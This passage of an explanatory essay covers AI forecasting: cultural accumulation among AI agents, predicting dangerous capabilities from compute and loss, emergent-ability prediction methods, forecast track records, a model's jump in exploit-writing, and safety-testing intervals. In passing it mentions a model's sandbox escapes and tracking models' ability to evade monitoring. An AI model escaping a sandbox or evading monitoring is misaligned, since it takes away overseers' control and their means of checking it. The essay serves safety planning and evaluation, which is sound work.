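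This is a good reason not to expect the human jump to repeat within a training run. It also suggests that human writing gave models a large head start, which would help explain how they became useful in so many fields so quickly. But the written record doesn't limit what they can do, because developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, and a model can find a correct answer that nobody has written down.

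### A possible second cultural step

Culture involves adding to inherited knowledge as well as learning it, and an ordinary language model doesn't add to it by itself. Whatever the model works out in a conversation is lost afterwards unless someone saves it or uses it in training. If many AI agents could reliably keep and share what they learn, they might start to build up a culture of their own.

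Yudkowsky considered in 2013 whether better sharing would bring another large gain. Suppose progress depends on the number of thinkers multiplied by the share of their knowledge that they pass on:

- 100 million thinkers who pass on nothing score 0.
- 100 million who pass on 1 percent score 1 million.
- 1,000 who pass on everything score 1,000.

The step from nothing to 1 percent is decisive, and a small group can't catch up later even by sharing perfectly. This supports Vinding's view that the big gain happens once. But Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already had most of the benefit, because the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had. AI agents also needn't be a small group, since developers can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and copying a model's parameters passes on everything in them without error.

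In a March 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Henrich about superhuman cultural learning in AI. Some evidence came that May, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which keeps a store of computer programs and their scores. Language models read some of the best programs and suggest changes, and the system tests the new versions and stores the good ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. When the researchers made the models start from the same initial program every time, the results were worse, so building on earlier work helped.

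AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to do part of the computation for training Gemini, the family of models it uses, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. In principle such gains could lead to further gains, as they do in human culture, but 1 percent is far too small to set off rapid growth.

In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one agent divides a question among several others and combines their findings. It did 90 percent better than a single agent on the company's own test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on another test the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, so much of the advantage may have come from doing more computation. Dividing up a question is also closer to teamwork than to passing knowledge down the generations.

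A better test would give two groups of agents the same model, the same amount of computation and the same long series of problems, but let only one group read and add to a shared set of notes. If AI agents can accumulate culture, the group with notes should keep extending its lead as the notes improve. If the lead appears at the start and then stays the same, the agents are only sharing the work. Researchers could also vary how accurately the notes are copied, to see whether knowledge is lost as fast as the agents add it when accuracy falls below some level.

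## How well dangerous AI capabilities can be forecast from scale

AI developers have to prepare safeguards for their next model before they know what it will be able to do. They can predict its loss well by training a few small models and extrapolating from the results, at least while the training method stays the same. Such extrapolation is much less reliable for dangerous capabilities, partly because developers now improve their models in ways that size doesn't measure.

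### From the size of a model to the harm it could do

A forecast that starts from size has four steps, and an error in any of them carries through to the end:

1. The number of parameters and the amount of training data give the training compute.
2. Training compute gives the loss.
3. Loss gives the score on a test of some dangerous ability.
4. The score gives the harm that people could do with the model.

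The first step is simple arithmetic for anyone who knows both the model's size and how much text it was trained on, but size alone isn't enough. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train. The model that Hoffmann's team trained had only 70 billion parameters but took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, because it was trained on far more text.

The second step relies on a scaling law, and researchers can get the law wrong by choosing poor training settings for their small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. They could see no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They still warn against extrapolating far, because small errors compound.

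The third step is weaker. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, whatever their size or architecture, which fits the loss thresholds Du's team found. But a developer can use this evidence only to infer abilities at a loss that some model has already reached. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

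The last step depends on people as well as models. An attacker needs access to the model and has to get past defenders, who may be using the same model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model adds. This is much closer to real harm than an exam score, but the test can't be run until the model is finished.

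### Why size has become a poor guide

Developers can get the same performance from less computation by improving their architectures, data and training methods. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Public estimates had typically been too high, so outsiders who used them to forecast capabilities would have started from the wrong scale.

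Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train PaLM in 2022, so a model trained with just under 10^26 used at most 40 times as much compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held from 2022 to 2026, better algorithms made training about 1,300 times as efficient. The rate is uncertain and may have varied, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the extra compute to have mattered more.

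At sixfold a year, the time it takes for a fixed training budget to buy ten times the effective compute is

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months. A developer who spends 10^26 operations on every model would, after two years, be getting what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations with the original methods. The same arithmetic applies to anyone trying to catch up. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is roughly what PaLM took.

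This is a problem for rules that use training compute to decide which models are dangerous. California's law on frontier AI, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. As capable models come to need less compute, a fixed threshold like this will miss more of them unless legislators keep lowering it.

Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to try out new methods, most of which fail. The total computing power a company has for experiments may therefore be a better predictor of how fast its models will improve than the size of any one training run, though it is much less useful for predicting which abilities they will gain.

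### What loss leaves out

Since loss already reflects better algorithms, a forecaster could skip the first two steps and start from loss. But loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

Mowshowitz points out that, in OpenAI's figures, there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost no progress in that time, yet models learned to reason at length and became useful as agents.

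Kaplan compared loss with an index that combines many tests into a single capability score. A Japanese summary of his post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on this index differ by 22 points. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, so that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at their rate. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

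Loss still seems to be a reasonable guide to capability when models have similar later training, but a bad one otherwise. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, and neither had the long training in reasoning that o1 and o3 went through. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The trend in loss can also change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the new rate, loss falls as much in two months as it previously did in more than a year. OpenAI measured the losses on a small set of text from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the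 curve is an artefact of the measurement. If the change is real, a forecast based on the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the fall in loss in 2026.

Loss would become even less informative if developers had a reason to manipulate it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but give an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

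### Methods for predicting an ability before it appears

When small models all score zero on a task, there is no trend to extrapolate, so most forecasting methods look for a version of the task on which those models score above zero.

The simplest is to measure success on each step, since a task with 20 steps can look impossible until the steps are nearly perfect. OpenAI used a related method for GPT-4 in 2023. For a set of short programming problems, it measured how often smaller models solved each problem over many attempts, and fitted the formula

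average of −ln(success rate) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

where *C* is training compute and *α* and *k* are constants. The logarithm makes rare successes count. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 100 would both probably score zero on a single try, but they are far apart on this scale. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted its success rates well for most groups of problems. It had to leave out problems that some of the smaller models never solved, and those are the ones that matter most for a new ability.

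Giving the small models help gets round this. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, turned each test into a series of easier versions in three ways. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they blended its predictions with those of a stronger model. In its simplest form, their law for a model's accuracy is

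accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *aC* + *bH* + *c*

where

- *C* is the logarithm of the model's training compute or size;
- *H* is the amount of help;
- *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the small models.

The full version also has a floor and a ceiling. Giving a model more help has much the same effect as making it bigger, so we can learn about a large model without help by testing a small model with a lot of it. On school mathematics problems, one series of models scored near zero without help until they reached 10^22 operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7 percent.

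Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 10^20 operations and used it to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23. The model scored 25.9 percent, within 3 points of the prediction. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across all their tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. But only one model was trained with 10^23 operations, and results near a jump can depend on the random seed. Their main results also leave out cases where even the largest model scored zero, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

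A third method is to fine-tune small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuned models gain an ability at a smaller size than usual, and at a smaller size still when given more examples. They measured this shift with different numbers of examples, then extrapolated to zero examples to estimate the size at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, they could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

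Outsiders can't train a company's small models, but they can look for patterns in published scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how Yangjun Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 by reducing each model's scores on many tests to a few underlying numbers, then relating those numbers to its performance on a new task. Kearns objects that the most important of these numbers is mostly a stand-in for model size, and that the method fits the quirks of the tests it uses. He got better predictions on held-back tests by allowing for size and measurement error separately.

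The capability index that Kaplan used works similarly. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index places models and tests on one scale of difficulty, even when few models have taken the same tests. A model is likely to pass tests well below its own level and fail those well above it. To predict which tests next year's model will pass, forecasters still have to guess its level, usually by extending the trend over time.

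| Method | Tested on | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each problem | Short programming problems | 1,000 times the compute | Close for most groups of problems |
| Hints | School mathematics | 1,000 times the compute | Within 3 points |
| Fine-tuning | Four standard tests | 4 times the compute | Correct in some cases |

A 1,000-fold forecast horizon applies only to models trained by the same method. If the budget is fixed and efficiency improves sixfold a year, effective compute takes almost four years to grow 1,000-fold, and no developer keeps the same methods for that long. The longest horizons are therefore useful mainly within one company, shortly before a large training run.

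The tests in the table were also short questions with known answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect that hints could help predict performance on long tasks. A developer could try this with old software flaws by giving the model part of a known attack, but flaws that nobody has found yet have no known solution to take hints from.

### How forecasts have compared with results

Most people who forecast AI progress extend past trends and adjust them by judgement, rather than using any of these methods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

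| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
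| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two were higher than most. His forecast for software tasks, six hours by the end of 2026, was better. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

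Todd says company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progress speeding up steadily as AI took over AI research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, reported that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. So progress was much faster than most people expected, but slower than at least one published forecast that assumed no sudden break.

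The rise on FrontierMath looks like a break in the trend because percentages are a misleading scale. Todd notes that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20. Near the top of a test, the error rate shrinks exponentially in the same way. Converting the score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), is a common way to handle both ends.

When Epoch AI, a research organisation, published FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved about 2 percent of the problems, or −3.9 in log-odds. By the end of 2025 they solved 40 percent, or −0.4, an average gain of 0.27 a month. Extending that line by nine months gives 2.0, or 88 percent, and the actual score in September 2026 was 94 percent. Two points make a very crude trend, and nobody could have drawn this line when Todd made his forecast in August 2025, because the second point did not exist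 yet. But the trend suggests that the rise from 40 to 94 percent was mostly the same fast improvement as before, in a range where a given gain in log-odds adds more percentage points.

The speed of improvement has changed, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one change to April 2024, after which the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. A change in a trend's slope is less dangerous than a sudden jump, because each new model is still only somewhat better than the last, but forecast errors keep growing until people notice the change.

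Noisy measurements make it harder to notice a change in a model's capabilities. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than tenfold.

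This record looks more like a fast trend with a few changes of slope than a series of jumps. The open mathematics problem is a partial exception, but a problem stays unsolved until the whole proof is right, so steady progress on the parts wouldn't have been visible in the record. A steady overall trend doesn't guarantee that each dangerous ability will improve steadily.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

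A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to crash a program or take control of it. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities, to fix them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, because it was so much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

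Anthropic tested the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It graded the resulting crashes in five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

| Crashes | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tier 3 | 1 | A handful at tiers 3 and 4 |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

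(The figure of 250 to 275 is the sum of 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2.) Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits "a step-change over previous frontier models". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up, but AI was already improving rapidly in this field. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers told it to and gave it access.

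Mythos Preview was less exceptional in general ability. It scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on the capability index, which puts it about five months ahead of that trend. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, scored within the margin of error of the old trend.

A five-month lead and a rise from zero to ten complete takeovers are compatible if a takeover needs several skills at once. Cheng and colleagues describe three: finding a complex vulnerability, turning it into a building block that gives some control over the program, and combining such blocks into a full attack. Mythos Preview produced about 2.3 times as many mild crashes as the earlier models. If it was also 2.3 times as likely to succeed at each of the three stages, it would achieve complete takeovers about 12 times (2.3³) as often. The earlier models would then be expected to achieve about 0.8 takeovers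 (10/12) in the same number of attempts, and would have had about a 44 percent chance of achieving none.

This is only a rough model, since the stages aren't independent and nobody measured them separately. But it shows that the results can be explained without an ability appearing suddenly. The number of mild crashes gave some warning of serious ones, but only to someone who knew how to forecast one from the other. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the ability improved further in November.

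Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It says these abilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model much better at fixing vulnerabilities. This explanation is believable, because a programmer who can trace how a complicated program behaves already has most of the skill needed to break it. But training a model to write and repair software is similar to training it to attack software, so the lack of explicit training does not mean the model had no relevant training.

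Forecasters therefore can't just watch for training aimed at dangerous capabilities. Holding back the dangerous ability alone also wouldn't be easy, since developers want models that program better more than almost anything else. The general index was a poor guide to timing, because it rose modestly while the most serious result went from absent to present.

### How often developers would need to test

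If forecasts are this unreliable, developers have to test often enough to catch a dangerous ability as it develops. The Frontier Model Forum describes published safety frameworks in which some companies name the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks and explain how and when they will test for them. Several early frameworks based the testing intervals on growth in effective compute. OpenAI said in its 2023 draft that it would test at every doubling. In 2024, Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind aimed that year to test at every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The companies have since revised these documents, and they also test models before release.

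The length of these intervals depends on how fast effective compute grows. The table assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year and, for the growing budget, that training compute also rises tenfold every 1.2 years, the trend Kearns gives for models since 2017.

| Increase in effective compute | With a fixed budget | With a growing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 4 to 5 months |
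| 6 times | 12 months | 6 months |

Whether that is often enough depends on how steeply the ability rises. In the worst case, an ability passes the warning level just after a test, and nobody finds out until the next one. The developer then needs time to add safeguards. So the rule is

time between tests + time to respond ≤ time from the warning level to the danger level

In the experiment with hints, scores on school mathematics rose from about zero to 26 percent as compute increased tenfold. If a dangerous ability improved at that rate, the same rise would take 15 months with a fixed budget and about seven with a growing one. A developer who needs three months to prepare safeguards would have to test at least every 12 months with a fixed budget and every four with a growing one, so the early frameworks would be roughly adequate.

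They would not be adequate for an ability that rises like the takeovers in Anthropic's tests, which went from none to ten between two models released two months apart. If safeguards take three months to prepare, no testing interval satisfies the rule. The developer has to prepare them in advance, set the warning level lower, or hold the model back after the test. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, offering it through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Its tests came early enough to change the release, even though they hadn't predicted the result.

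A lower warning level only helps if the test can detect rare successes. Ten takeovers in 7,000 attempts is a success rate of about 0.14 percent. At that rate, a test with 100 attempts would produce no takeovers 87 percent of the time. Testers would need about 2,100 attempts, which attackers are able to make, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Scheduling tests by measured ability, instead of by the calendar or by compute, would also help. If an attack has *k* stages, and the success rate at each stage rises by a factor of *r*, the success rate for the whole attack rises by a factor of *r*^*k*. For that rate to no more than double between tests, *r* can be at most 2^(1/*k*), which is about 1.26 for three stages and 1.07 for ten. A developer could run an automatic test of the individual stages that takes little compute on copies of the model saved during training, and run the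 full set of tests whenever the success rates at the stages have risen by that factor.

Such tests would have to cover models that the company never releases. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was markedly more capable than Anthropic's best released model. Tests run every six months could miss all three. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan proposes pacing development by tracking general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

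Calendar intervals between tests are least reliable after a pause in training. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies agree to stop training stronger models but keep looking for better methods, they build up unused improvements. The first model trained afterwards could include many months of algorithmic progress, so the last test before the pause would be a poor guide to it, even if the new model were no larger.
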